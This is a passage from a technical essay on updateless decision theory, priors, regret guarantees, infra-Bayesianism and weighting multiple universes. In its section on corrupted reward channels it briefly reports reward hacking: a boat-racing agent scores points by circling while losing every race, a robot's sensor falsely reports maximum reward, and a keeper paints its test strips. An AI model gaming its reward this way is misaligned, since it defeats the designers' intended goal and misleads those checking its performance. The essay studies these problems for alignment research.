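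It also isn't clear which prior the agent should use. If other agents may have examined its code before deciding whether to create it, the earliest relevant commitments date from before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. Starting later, when it knows some basic facts, seems more sensible. Wyeth says the agent can't simply make all its commitments at that point because it can't think through every possible one at once, so UDT is partly a way of coping with limited computing power.

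An agent with limited computing power is also uncertain about mathematics. Dai's theory treats this uncertainty like any other, so the agent would follow commitments it would have made before doing a calculation. Wyeth objects that the agent may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics, and he says he wouldn't build a robot that way.

In Demski's example, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. After a hundred weeks the agent has paid $10,000. It keeps paying because by its prior this is still a good bargain, since heads would have brought it $1,000,000. In another version, Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. The agent gave each value a probability of one half before it knew the digit, and it keeps paying for the sake of a world in which that digit is different.

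Wyeth prefers an agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose its commitments, and judges each one by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had made that commitment. Such an agent can commit to paying if it expects to meet Omega, but it would presumably refuse in Nesov's version, where it first hears of the game after the coin lands tails. Wyeth concedes that the agent might rewrite itself just after its creation, while it still knows almost nothing, and so inherit many of UDT's problems. He hopes it would need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself, and would know more by then.

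### Can an updateless agent have a better prior?

Updating agents can also suffer from a bad prior. If an agent is convinced that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, nothing it observes during its life will change its mind. The problem is wider for an updateless agent, because a bad prior can also affect its decisions about worlds that its observations have ruled out.

Demski imagines a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for refusing counterfactual muggings in other worlds. Suppose the prior assigns 1% to Lizard World and 99% to Earth, where Omega operates. An updating agent on Earth soon all but rules out Lizard World. An updateless agent values paying Omega at 0.99 × 4,950, or about 4,900, so it refuses if the lizards' reward is larger than about 490,000. No amount of experience on Earth will change this. Other worlds might reward the opposite behaviour,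 but there is no reason to expect the effects to cancel out exactly.

An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and broad priors contain many hypotheses like this one. So, as Demski points out, the usual claim that UDT solves counterfactual mugging depends on the prior matching the description of the game and containing nothing else that matters. He considers requiring the agent to update on every observation, but only after a delay. Faced with the long series of demands based on one coin, the agent would then pay Omega at first and later stop. He doesn't endorse this as a rule of rationality.

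A defender of UDT can reply that it gives up utility in one situation only for a good reason, a larger expected gain elsewhere, and that an agent that updates would want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior need not be a good reason, and that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would leave their own decision rule unchanged (a "tiling" result). His later *Understanding Trust* gives some basic tiling results, but only as mathematical sketches.

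Demski also asks which prior a designer should give an artificial agent. Suppose the designers have narrowed their prior down to two candidates and can't tell which one is theirs, but the agent could find out. If they build in a fifty-fifty mixture and the agent never updates on which is right, it may sacrifice a great deal for the sake of the wrong one. The designers would want it to learn which prior is right and then be updateless with respect to that prior. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

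In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that when an agent becomes aware of a possibility it hadn't conceived of, it should revise its prior to include it and re-evaluate its commitments by the revised prior. Suppose an agent committed to paying Omega had never thought of No-mega, and now concludes that it should have given No-mega a probability of 40% from the start. Paying Omega is then worth 0.6 × 4,950 = 2,970, and refusing is worth 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000, so the agent drops its commitment without updating on the coin. If the revised probability of No-mega had been 10%, it would still pay on tails.

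The same method would let the keeper of the well respond to the stuck strip. It doesn't help an agent that has always been aware of the lizards but gives them too much weight. It also leaves open what the revised prior should be, and Pettigrew's results suggest that rationality doesn't determine it.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* suggests that an agent use its current beliefs for an action's ordinary effects on the future, but use an earlier self's beliefs for effects on situations it could have been in but isn't. This earlier self is the most recent one that didn't yet know which situation would arise. In the repeated game with one coin, it is the agent just before Omega first revealed the toss, when the agent already knew everything else it had learned about the world. In Lizard World, it may be a newborn self that didn't know which planet it was on.

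The agent can break these rules and override what its earlier self would have wanted if the stakes turn out to be much higher than that self expected. The rules depend on strong assumptions, for instance that a later self's estimates won't be predictably wrong. The algorithm was meant to appear in the eighth of ten posts, but the series' page lists only five.

Diffractor argues that UDT made little progress for a decade because its prior covers too much. If an environment can respond to the whole policy in any way, then for every policy there is an environment that rewards that policy and punishes all others, and nothing the agent learns in one such environment helps it in another. To choose well, the agent would need to know a lot about its environment in advance, and discussions of UDT usually put that knowledge into the prior without explaining where it came from. Diffractor proposes considering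 only environments with enough structure for an agent to learn, and looking for an algorithm that eventually does well in all of them.

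## Guarantees in every world against averages under a prior

Diffractor proposes that an agent should do well in every environment of some class. This standard differs from maximizing expected utility, because an agent that does best on average under its prior may still do very badly in a particular world, which could be the real one.

Learning theorists measure this with regret, which is how much less utility a policy gets in a given world than the best policy for that world. ("World" here means the environment alone, without the agent's actions.) If the well is clean, the best policy is never to treat it, for a utility of 1. If it is poisoned, the best policy is always to treat it, for 0.7. The keeper's four policies compare as follows:

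| Policy | Regret if the well is clean | Regret if it is poisoned | Average regret with a prior of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow the strip | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.046 |
| always treat | 0.30 | 0 | 0.180 |
| never treat | 0 | 0.70 | 0.280 |
| do the opposite of what the strip suggests | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.414 |

Only the last column depends on the prior. As long as the strip is right 90% of the time, a keeper who follows it has a regret of at most 0.07, whether six wells in ten are clean or one in twenty. This is a per-world, or frequentist, guarantee. Maximising expected utility can favour a policy with a weaker guarantee. If the prior probability that the well is clean is 0.2, the keeper should always treat it, even though that policy has a regret of 0.3 when the well is clean.

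More evidence improves the guarantee. If the keeper dips three strips with independent errors and follows the majority, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the worst-case regret falls from 0.07 to about 0.02. Learning theorists want a similar improvement over a long series of choices, with the average regret per step shrinking towards zero in every world of some class. An agent with this guarantee can start with a poor prior and still do well eventually, provided the real world belongs to the class.

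### Two worlds that look the same

No such guarantee is possible if the agent's observations never depend on which world it is in. Suppose action a is worth 1 in world A and 0 in world B, action b is worth 0 in A and 1 in B, and the agent sees the same things in both worlds. If it chooses a with probability q, its regret is 1 − q in world A and q in world B. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

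Repeating the choice doesn't help. Let the agent choose n times, and let m be the expected number of times it chooses a. Its observations are the same in both worlds, so m is too, even if the agent remembers everything and randomizes. Its expected total regret is n − m in world A and m in world B, and the larger of these is at least n/2. So in at least one of the worlds, its average regret per choice is at least 1/2.

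Now give the agent a prior of 0.9 for world A. The conversion assigns a utility of 0.9 to choosing a and 0.1 to choosing b:

| Policy | Regret in world A | Regret in world B | Average regret under the prior | Regret by the converted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| always b | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Always choosing a has no regret by the converted utility, because a is worth 0.9 in both worlds by that measure and nothing is worth more. In world B, however, its real utility is 0 and its regret is as large as it could be. The conversion ranks the policies correctly by expected utility, but a guarantee about the converted utility is not a guarantee about U. (Paying Omega has the same weakness, since the policy with the best average loses $100 on tails.)

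*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that the conversion can also hide the average regret under the prior, known as Bayesian regret. In one example, an agent always sees the same observation. It gets an unseen reward of 1/2 at the first step, and from then on one of its two actions earns 1 and the other earns 0. If the agent considers both actions equally likely to be the good one, the converted reward is 1/2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy is worth 5 under the converted reward, so none has regret. But an agent that knew which action was good would get 9.5, so the true Bayesian regret is 4.5. Converted regret compares the agent with a rival that knows how the observations will unfold but "still pretends not to know the true environment" when it calculates rewards.

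### When observed rewards may be false

The agent in the two-world example gets no feedback about U. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) show in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that feedback doesn't help if there is no limit on how it could be wrong. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. They cite an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. They also imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

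Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that any true rewards and any corruption function are possible. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy there is. The proof gives every world a mirror world:

1. Replace each true reward r with 1 − r, and change the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent then behaves identically in both worlds.
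2. Pick the world with the largest gap between the highest total reward M and the lowest total m that any policy could get there.
3. If the agent's true total over t steps is G in this world, it is t − G in the mirror world, where the best possible total is t − m.
4. Its regret is therefore M − G in one world and G − m in the other. These add up to M − m, the largest regret any policy can have, so one of them is at least half of it.

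Avoiding the shower doesn't solve the robot's problem, because if it bakes cakes instead, the reward it sees for cakes may be false while the one it sees for the shower is true.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that at most two states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They consider an agent that, like one using E[U | h], treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward under its prior. In one class of such worlds, its average regret per step can still approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, this limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

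After the agent has visited every state, it settles in the one with the highest expected true reward. But the class contains another world with the same observed rewards, in which this state has the lowest true reward and some state that looks poor has a true reward of 1. The agent behaves the same way in that world. This happens under almost any prior, though some very uniform priors avoid it by leaving several states tied for best. The average regret under the prior can still be small if the bad world is improbable.

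Everitt and colleagues discuss quantilisation, which can limit the damage by having the agent pick at random among options that look good instead of always taking the one that looks best. Suppose 20 of the 100 states show a reward of at least 0.8, and the agent picks one of these at random and stays there. At most two of the 20 are corrupt, so the expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The expected regret is then at most 0.28 per step in every world of the class, whatever the prior.

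Better feedback can remove the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence against a falsely high reward in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues also consider feedback about other states, such as stories or a supervisor's evaluations. If at most q states give false reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote among more than 2q states, or from one state it knows to be safe. If it can do this for every state and can always get from any state to any other, an agent that maximizes expected true reward has average regret that shrinks to zero in every world of the class. An agent that acts on a prior can therefore have a per-world guarantee, as long as its observations eventually distinguish the worlds.

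### A prior that discourages exploration

Evidence is useful only if the agent collects it. AIXI always observes its rewards, and they are accurate by definition, but a dogmatic prior can still keep it from exploring. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct such a prior for any computable policy, starting from an ordinary universal prior, which gives every computable environment some weight.

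They add an environment that punishes any deviation from the policy but otherwise behaves as the ordinary prior predicts. As long as the agent follows the policy, the added environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. Suppose the added environment has 10/11 of the weight and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent then expects at most 1/11 from deviating, so it will follow the policy as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1, even if another policy would earn an average of 1.

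Such an agent can do worse than one that guesses at random. If it gets a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow the policy and average 1/3 per bit, while random guesses would average 1/2. It is hard to rule out such priors by choosing a natural programming language, because the language that produces this one needs only a few extra bits to run any program written in the ordinary language. Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a criterion that singles out a natural language.

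They go through the ways in which people had hoped to call AIXI optimal:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| highest expected reward under a universal prior | every computable policy comes as close as one likes under some universal prior |
| no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in one (Pareto optimality) | every policy meets it |
| expected future reward approaches the best possible in every computable environment | no policy meets it |
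| the same, but only on average over time | AIXI fails, but a variant with extra exploration succeeds |

Every policy is Pareto optimal because, for any rival that behaves differently at some point, the class contains an environment where the rival does worse. That environment leads both policies to the point where they differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the original policy would and 0 to any other. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to its prior.

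There are exceptions in narrower classes of environments. If the agent observes the full state of its environment, can always get from one state to another, and looks further and further ahead, the best policy under a prior approaches the best possible reward. In the class of all computable environments, extra exploration helps. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions this as a remedy for bad priors.

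Leike and Hutter doubt that the last criterion in the table is a good one. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap, where every policy is equally bad and regret from then on is zero. The variant that meets it also has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration helps against a dogmatic prior because an agent that deviates would see the higher rewards, but it can't help in the two-world example, where no action reveals anything.

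### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy asks which unseen rewards an agent could learn to maximize. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. Alice usually won't see the result, but someone could go and check. Her concern differs from caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not it exists. Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to the observable consequences of hidden states rather than to the states themselves.

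Kosoy describes a state by the probabilities of everything the agent could observe from then on, for every sequence of actions it might take, and calls this an "instrumental state". Two hidden states with the same probabilities are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. If one state's probabilities are a mixture of two others', with weights 0.3 and 0.7, its reward must be the same mixture of theirs, because no observation could distinguish it from a lottery between the two. She also requires continuity, so that differences that appear only very late have little effect on the reward. A function that satisfies these conditions is an instrumental reward function.

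She proves that these are exactly the rewards that some experiment can estimate. An experiment consists of a policy that eventually stops in every possible environment and a bounded score for what the agent saw. The average score must equal the reward of the state at the start of the experiment, though a single score can be far off.

The test strip is such an experiment if the keeper can dip one whenever it likes. If a "clean" reading scores 1.125 and a "poison" reading scores −0.125, a clean well has an average score of 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a poisoned well has an average score of 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. No experiment can distinguish wells in this way for a second poison that affects no observation.

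This definition also brings back the problem of the painted strip. If the keeper can paint its strips so that they always show "clean", the average score rises to 1.125, which is higher than the score for a clean well. An instrumental reward depends only on what the agent would observe, so the designer has to choose an experiment whose result can't be faked with paint, such as one that first checks the strip on water known to be poisoned.

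The agent doesn't have to run its experiment all the time. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look inside, but opening it makes the equipment move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The machine should experiment until it knows which levers work, then mostly keep the shutter closed.

For rewards of this kind, Kosoy proves a bound on Bayesian regret. It relies on several assumptions:

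- The agent observes the current state at every step, but only as a label whose meaning it may not know. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- There are no traps, so no mistake costs more than a bounded amount of future reward, however patient the agent is.
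- The expected length of the experiment is bounded, whatever the environment.

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the average regret per step goes to zero at least as fast as the cube root of 1 − γ, apart from a logarithmic factor. Making 1 − γ a thousand times smaller cuts the bound on regret by a factor of about 10. With visible rewards, the bound shrinks with the square root instead, so the same change cuts it by a factor of about 32. Longer experiments and a more complicated class of possible rewards raise the bound.

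This is still an average under the prior, but it also limits regret in individual worlds. Regret is never negative, so if the average is at most r, a world with prior probability p can't have a regret above r/p. In the two-world example, an average regret of 0.1 allows a regret of 0.1/0.1 = 1 in world B. Under Kosoy's assumptions r shrinks to zero, so regret also shrinks to zero in every world with positive prior probability. The less probable a world is, the longer this takes. With infinitely many worlds, each may have probability zero, and then the bound guarantees nothing about any particular world.

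The conditions exclude some preferences that seem reasonable. A robot bodyguard might have to block a bullet with its own body. If a dead robot receives the same empty observation forever, there is only one instrumental state for being dead, so dying to save someone has the same reward as dying in vain. Death is also a trap, which the bound doesn't allow. Kosoy notes that one could give up the guarantee and use the prior alone, and then unobservable rewards are no problem. She hopes to keep a guarantee by letting the agent consult an adviser who knows about the traps, but she leaves this for future work.

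### Rewards that sometimes stay hidden

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study how agents can learn when their rewards pass through a monitor, such as a human supervisor who is sometimes away. The environment produces a reward at every step, and the monitor either shows it to the agent or hides it. The agent can influence the monitor, for instance by pressing a button that switches it on. The monitor never shows a false reward, so the corruption that Everitt and colleagues study can't occur.

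If the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances, it can learn the best policy. If some rewards are always hidden, the agent can't distinguish the real problem from others in which those rewards are different. In that case, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the "minimax-optimal" policy, which is the best one when every hidden reward has its lowest possible value.

Their algorithm has to be optimistic enough to explore and pessimistic enough to stay away from rewards it will never see. It handles this in three ways:

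- It adds a bonus to the estimated value of options it has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so after 100 tries it is a tenth of its original size.
- It assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it has never observed.
- It sets aside some episodes for uncovering hidden rewards. In these, it calculates how likely another try could still be to reveal the reward. With one choice of settings, this upper limit is 39% after ten failures and 5% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up.

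With high probability, the algorithm's policy is within ε of the best worst-case value at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, that number grows no faster than

S · A · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, including the monitor's, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the lowest probability, other than zero, with which the monitor shows a reward. Halving ε multiplies the limit by 8, and a monitor that shows rewards 5% of the time multiplies it by 20 compared with one that always does. Kazemipour and colleagues show that the dependence on ρ can't be much improved. They describe this as the first such bound for monitored problems.

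Kazemipour and colleagues compared their algorithm with Directed-E², the best earlier one, on 48 benchmarks. Theirs was clearly better on 43 and about equal on the other five. In one test, the agent moves around a grid where a treasure chest is worth 1, gold bars 0.1 and a snake −10. Some squares have a reward of −10 that the agent never observes. The new algorithm learned to avoid those squares and reach the treasure, even with a monitor that worked only 5% of the time. When it knew in advance how that monitor behaved, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

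Directed-E² kept visiting the hidden squares because it starts with random estimates of the rewards, and nothing it saw there could correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also eventually learn to avoid them if it started with pessimistic estimates. The test also favours pessimism, since the hidden rewards were the worst possible. If one of the hidden squares had held a better treasure, the new algorithm would still have avoided it. The algorithm also counts how often it has tried each action in each state, so it works only where there are few enough states to list.

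In the two-world example, this method assigns a value of 0 to both a and b, a combination that occurs in neither world. If a third action with a visible reward of 0.3 were available, an agent using the method would choose it, even though tossing a fair coin between a and b guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 in both worlds. The method treats each hidden reward separately, which leaves out the fact that one of the two actions must be good.

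### Sets of distributions instead of one prior

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Diffractor, can take such facts into account. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world precisely and leave the rest open. The agent calculates each policy's expected utility under every distribution in the set and takes the lowest, much as the Choquet integral does for missing probability. It then chooses the policy with the highest minimum. The update rule with λ and b from the previous section belongs to this theory.

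Kosoy claims that it combines the strengths of Bayesian and frequentist methods. The agent can still have a prior over several such sets and learn from experience which of them fits. The agent also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities within a set. If the real distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the lowest value it calculated. This is useful when the world is too complicated for the agent to have an accurate hypothesis about all of it, as it always is for an agent much smaller than its environment.

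A guarantee about utility can favor a different policy from a guarantee about regret. Suppose the keeper of the well has a set containing every prior, from certainly clean to certainly poisoned. Both policies do worst on utility when the well is poisoned, where following the strip gets 0.63 and always treating gets 0.7. A keeper who maximizes worst-case utility therefore ignores the strip and always treats the well, although following the strip has a much lower worst-case regret (0.07 instead of 0.3). Even a thousand strips wouldn't change the keeper's choice, because no policy gets more than 0.7 from a poisoned well. To learn from the strip, the keeper has to treat "clean" and "poisoned" as separate hypotheses and weight them, which amounts to an ordinary prior.

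In the two-world example, what the theory recommends depends on which distributions are in the set:

| Probability of world A | Best policy | Worst-case expected utility | Regret in world A | Regret in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.9 | always a | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95 | always a | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| anywhere from 0 to 1 | toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A guarantee over a set of priors doesn't necessarily hold in every world. In the second row, the guarantee covers all priors between 0.8 and 0.95 but not world B, where the agent gets nothing. In the last row, the set includes, for each world, the prior that gives it probability 1, and the agent gets the best guarantee possible.

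Infra-Bayesianism measures regret against the best worst-case value for a hypothesis, not against the best policy for the actual world, so the coin toss has zero regret. As with the converted utility, regret is zero only because the standard of comparison is weaker. An agent that knew which world it was in would still get twice as much, and infra-Bayesianism can't close that gap because the agent's history contains no evidence of which world is real. If the agent was right to give world A a probability of 0.9, the coin toss also lowers its expected utility by 0.4.

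## Many possible universes: how likely, or how much they matter

So far, we have assumed that only one world is real, and each world's weight in the expected utility sum has been the probability that it is the real one. But the sum also makes sense if all the worlds exist. It then adds up utility across all of them, weighting each world by how much it matters.

The keeper of the well can interpret 0.6 and 0.4 as the probabilities that a single well is clean or poisoned. It can also suppose that there are two universes, one with a clean well and one with a poisoned well, and that it gives 60% of its concern to the first and 40% to the second. The arithmetic is the same, so the keeper treats the same wells under either interpretation.

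### Trading weight for utility

Suppose the keeper doubles the weight of the poisoned universe and halves every utility in it. The weights become 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.429 and 0.571 once they are scaled to sum to 1. Treating a poisoned well is now worth 0.35, and leaving it alone is still worth 0. The four histories change as follows:

| Complete history | Original utility | Utility after the exchange |
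|---|---|---|
| strip shows "clean", agent leaves the well alone | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| strip shows "clean", agent treats the well | 0.7 | 0.655 |
| strip shows "poison", agent leaves the well alone | 0.143 | 0.077 |
| strip shows "poison", agent treats the well | 0.7 | 0.377 |

Every number has fallen, but the better action after each reading hasn't changed. The ranking of whole policies hasn't changed either, because the exchange divides every policy's expected utility by 1.4. In general, multiplying any hypothesis's weight by a positive number and dividing its utilities by the same number leaves the products of weight and utility unchanged, and the agent's choices depend only on those products.

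Utilities over observations are therefore meaningful only together with the weights. If the keeper combined the right-hand column with its original probabilities, it would get 0.58 × 0.871 + 0.42 × 0.377 = 0.663 for following the strip. The correct figure is 0.834 under the old weights and 0.596 under the new ones.

The keeper's choices also leave open the overall level of utility in each universe. Adding 10 to every utility in the poisoned universe makes "poison, then treat" worth about 9.27 and "clean, then leave alone" worth only 1.62. The keeper still acts as before, because nothing it does affects whether the well started out poisoned. Its choices therefore fix only each universe's weight multiplied by the differences in utility within that universe.

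Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed and who privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She values money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in that case, she will pay up to about 18 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if he recovers. An observer who treats that price as her probability will think she is more hopeful than she is. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, notes that any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits her choices if one rescales her utilities to match.

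L. J. Savage, whose theory derives probabilities from choices, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious but said he would live with it until something better came along. *The shape of incomplete preferences* concludes that the problem makes his definition of subjective probability, and the other classic ones, arbitrary. The Choquet integral doesn't help, since *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) quotes Hong and Wakker as finding that preferences determine only a product there too.

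Some theorists don't mind, because the products of probability and utility are enough to predict what someone will choose. Tsakas replies that people often want to know a belief for other reasons, as when an investor asks an expert about house prices. His solution is to ask about something else and infer the belief from the answers. Suppose the husband joins a trial in which half the patients get a drug and half a placebo, and his wife thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%. If he recovers, she should pay 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if he had the placebo. If he doesn't, she should pay 56 cents. The value of money to her cancels out of each price, because his health is the same whether the ticket pays or not. Weighted by the chances that he does and doesn't recover, the two prices average to 50 cents, matching the announced 50% chance of a placebo, only if his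 overall chance of recovery is 20%. Bayes' rule then gives her belief about his chance of recovery on the placebo as 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 10%.

This works because someone outside the problem announced the 50%. With universes, an overall probability like that would already be a weighting of the universes, which is what we are trying to find. A coin with the same odds in every universe doesn't help, because its result is no evidence about which universe we are in. Tsakas also assumes that his subjects have actual beliefs to discover, and some people deny that weights on universes reflect any such beliefs.

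### What could the weights be?

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, considers four answers in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* and finds something wrong with each:

| Which worlds are real | What a weight measures | Dai's worry |
|---|---|---|
| one | how likely the world is to be the real one | it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky |
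| all | how likely I am to be in that world | before any observation there is no reason to favour one world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| all, to different degrees | how real the world is | it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what decides it |
| all | how much I care about the world | this seems arbitrary too, though perhaps values are allowed to be |

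The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many worlds. Any equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero.

Dai thinks the main problem with all four is arbitrariness. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. Solomonoff's weights, for example, depend on a choice of universal computer, and it isn't clear where that choice could come from. One might answer that evolution built useful information into our genes. Dai replies that if we can trust our genes, it is because evolution roughly imitates updating, so evolution needs a prior too.

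Dai leans towards the fourth answer because arbitrariness is less of a problem for it than for the others. It also suits an updateless agent, which never rules out a universe. He admits that it may only turn one hard problem into another about values, which may never be solved.

The essay *PSA* describes two camps. One takes the weights to be objective, usually with simpler universes weighing more, and the essay places the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in it. The other, which includes Dai and the agent foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant, takes the weights to be a caring measure. Garrabrant thinks that no mathematically possible universe exists more than another. But he cares more about universes with simple laws, so he makes the same decisions he would make if he believed in Solomonoff's prior. He prepares for the orderly futures that simple laws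 produce because the universes where they happen matter more to him, and he doubts that expecting something amounts to more than this.

The obvious worry is wishful thinking. If I may choose my weights, I could give all of them to universes in which everything turns out well. One commenter on Dai's essay raised this objection at length. Dai answered that the commenter presumably does care about the other universes, and asked whether a watertight proof that all worlds are real would make him put his savings into lottery tickets. If it wouldn't, he already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point but still felt there was a fact about what he would go on to experience.

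In the well example, a keeper that gave the clean universe a weight of 1 would leave every well alone and score a perfect 1 by its own measure, but the people drinking from the poisoned well would be just as ill. If the weights represent how much the keeper cares about each universe, it has made no mistake about the facts but has stopped caring about those people, which seems worse than holding a wrong belief. I think Dai's reply correctly shows that changing one's weights on purpose is as pointless as changing one's utility function on purpose, but it doesn't show which weights to have.

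### Does simplicity deserve the weight?

David Matolcsi accepts that the weights express how much we care about each universe, but not that we should care more about simpler ones. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he says one could just as well rank universes by how dramatic they are, giving the most dramatic a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. He finds this about as compelling as ranking them by their mathematics. He argues that people like simplicity because they have already seen physics succeed, so a prior that favours simple worlds already reflects that evidence. If a voice from a burning bush told him the world was full of miracles, he wouldn't reply that he had already decided to care only about worlds with short equations.

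Matolcsi spreads his care over many distributions of worlds and caps how much each can contribute to his total utility. A distribution that gets 2% of his care can supply at most 2% of that total, even if he discovers a hundred times as many stars. He gives only about 0.1% of his care to worlds weighted by simplicity.

He still ends up working mostly for simple worlds, because he can't see how to affect the others. He gives a 0.1% probability that someone in an apparently simple world is well placed to promote whatever else he cares about, then divides by four because such stories are contrived. The 99.9% of his care that lies outside simple worlds therefore contributes 0.999 × 0.001 / 4, or about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% from simple worlds. This makes up a fifth of his total influence. He cuts that share to 10% because he seems to live at an unusually important time for simple worlds,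 and then to 1% because he has so little idea what would help the others. He says the numbers are more or less made up, but the calculation shows how someone can reject the simplicity prior and still act much like a person who accepts it.

A comment on *I like simplicity but not that much* suggests that the universal prior may be a distraction, and that progress requires first understanding what it means to say that someone should have certain values. People don't have built-in utility functions, so there may be no existing caring measure to find.

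If all the universes are real, an agent can't use an observation to learn which of them exists, but it can use one to learn where its action makes a difference. Kosoy's *The Role of Physics in UDT* explains how this works for updateless agents. Suppose an agent's observations support some theory of physics, and it is deciding what to do after exactly those observations. If its decision has no appreciable connection with what happens in universes where the theory is false, those universes add roughly the same amount to the total whatever it decides, so it can ignore them when comparing its options. For most decisions, this has the same effect as updating.

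### Adding up without weights

*PSA* objects to both camps. Objective simplicity weights imply that people matter more if they are easier to locate in their universe, and the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of computer. A caring measure makes probability, and perhaps existence, depend on what somebody happens to want. The essay proposes dropping the weights and adding up everything in every universe.

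Ordinary arithmetic can't do this, because infinity plus one is still infinity, so saving one more village wouldn't change the total. Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* assigns hyperreal values to divergent sums, and adding one to an infinite hyperreal number makes it larger. *PSA* expresses the hope that something similar would let an agent count every place where its observations occur, count what follows each of them, and divide.

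The answer depends on the order of counting. Suppose infinitely many universes have a clean well and infinitely many have a poisoned one. If we count them alternately, the share of clean wells approaches 1/2. If we count two clean wells for every poisoned one, it approaches 2/3, even though both counts eventually include every universe. *PSA* acknowledges the problem, and one commenter considers it fatal. The essay suggests that the only principled order may be one that a universal computer provides, but that order would then serve the same purpose as the weights.

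Another commenter points out that simplicity weights already come from a kind of counting. If we run every string of L bits as a program, a program that needs only its first ℓ bits ignores the rest, so 2^(L−ℓ) of the 2^L strings do the same thing, a share of 2^(−ℓ). A universe that takes 10 bits to specify therefore turns up eight times as often as one that takes 13. Because every string counts equally, this removes some of the apparent unfairness of caring less about people because their physics is complicated. But the count depends on the choice of computer, and *PSA*'s author objects that comparing programs of equal length already favours short descriptions.

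The proposal also doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains, observers that arise from random fluctuations and have false memories of an orderly past. Simplicity weights make such observers negligible because locating them takes so much information. *PSA* presents the weightless approach as neglected and worth trying, with the details still to be worked out, which seems fair.

### A discount that wears off

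In Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an agent that looks for gliders discounts a glider at time t by a factor of β^t. Solomonoff's weights undo much of this discount.

A program that prints a universe as a sequence of zeros and ones can be modified to discard everything before step T. The new program prints a universe that starts at step T of the old one, so the discount restarts there. The modification lengthens the program by roughly K(T), the number of bits in the shortest description of T. Events at step T therefore keep a weight of around 2^(−K(T)), however steep the original discount was.

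If β is 0.99, the discount at step 10^100 has more than 10^97 zeros after the decimal point. But the six characters "10^100" take only 48 bits, so the shortened universe, which begins at that step, keeps about one part in 280 trillion of the original's weight. An agent that supposedly ignores the distant future would therefore still care about it a great deal, because the same events also occur at the start of another possible universe.

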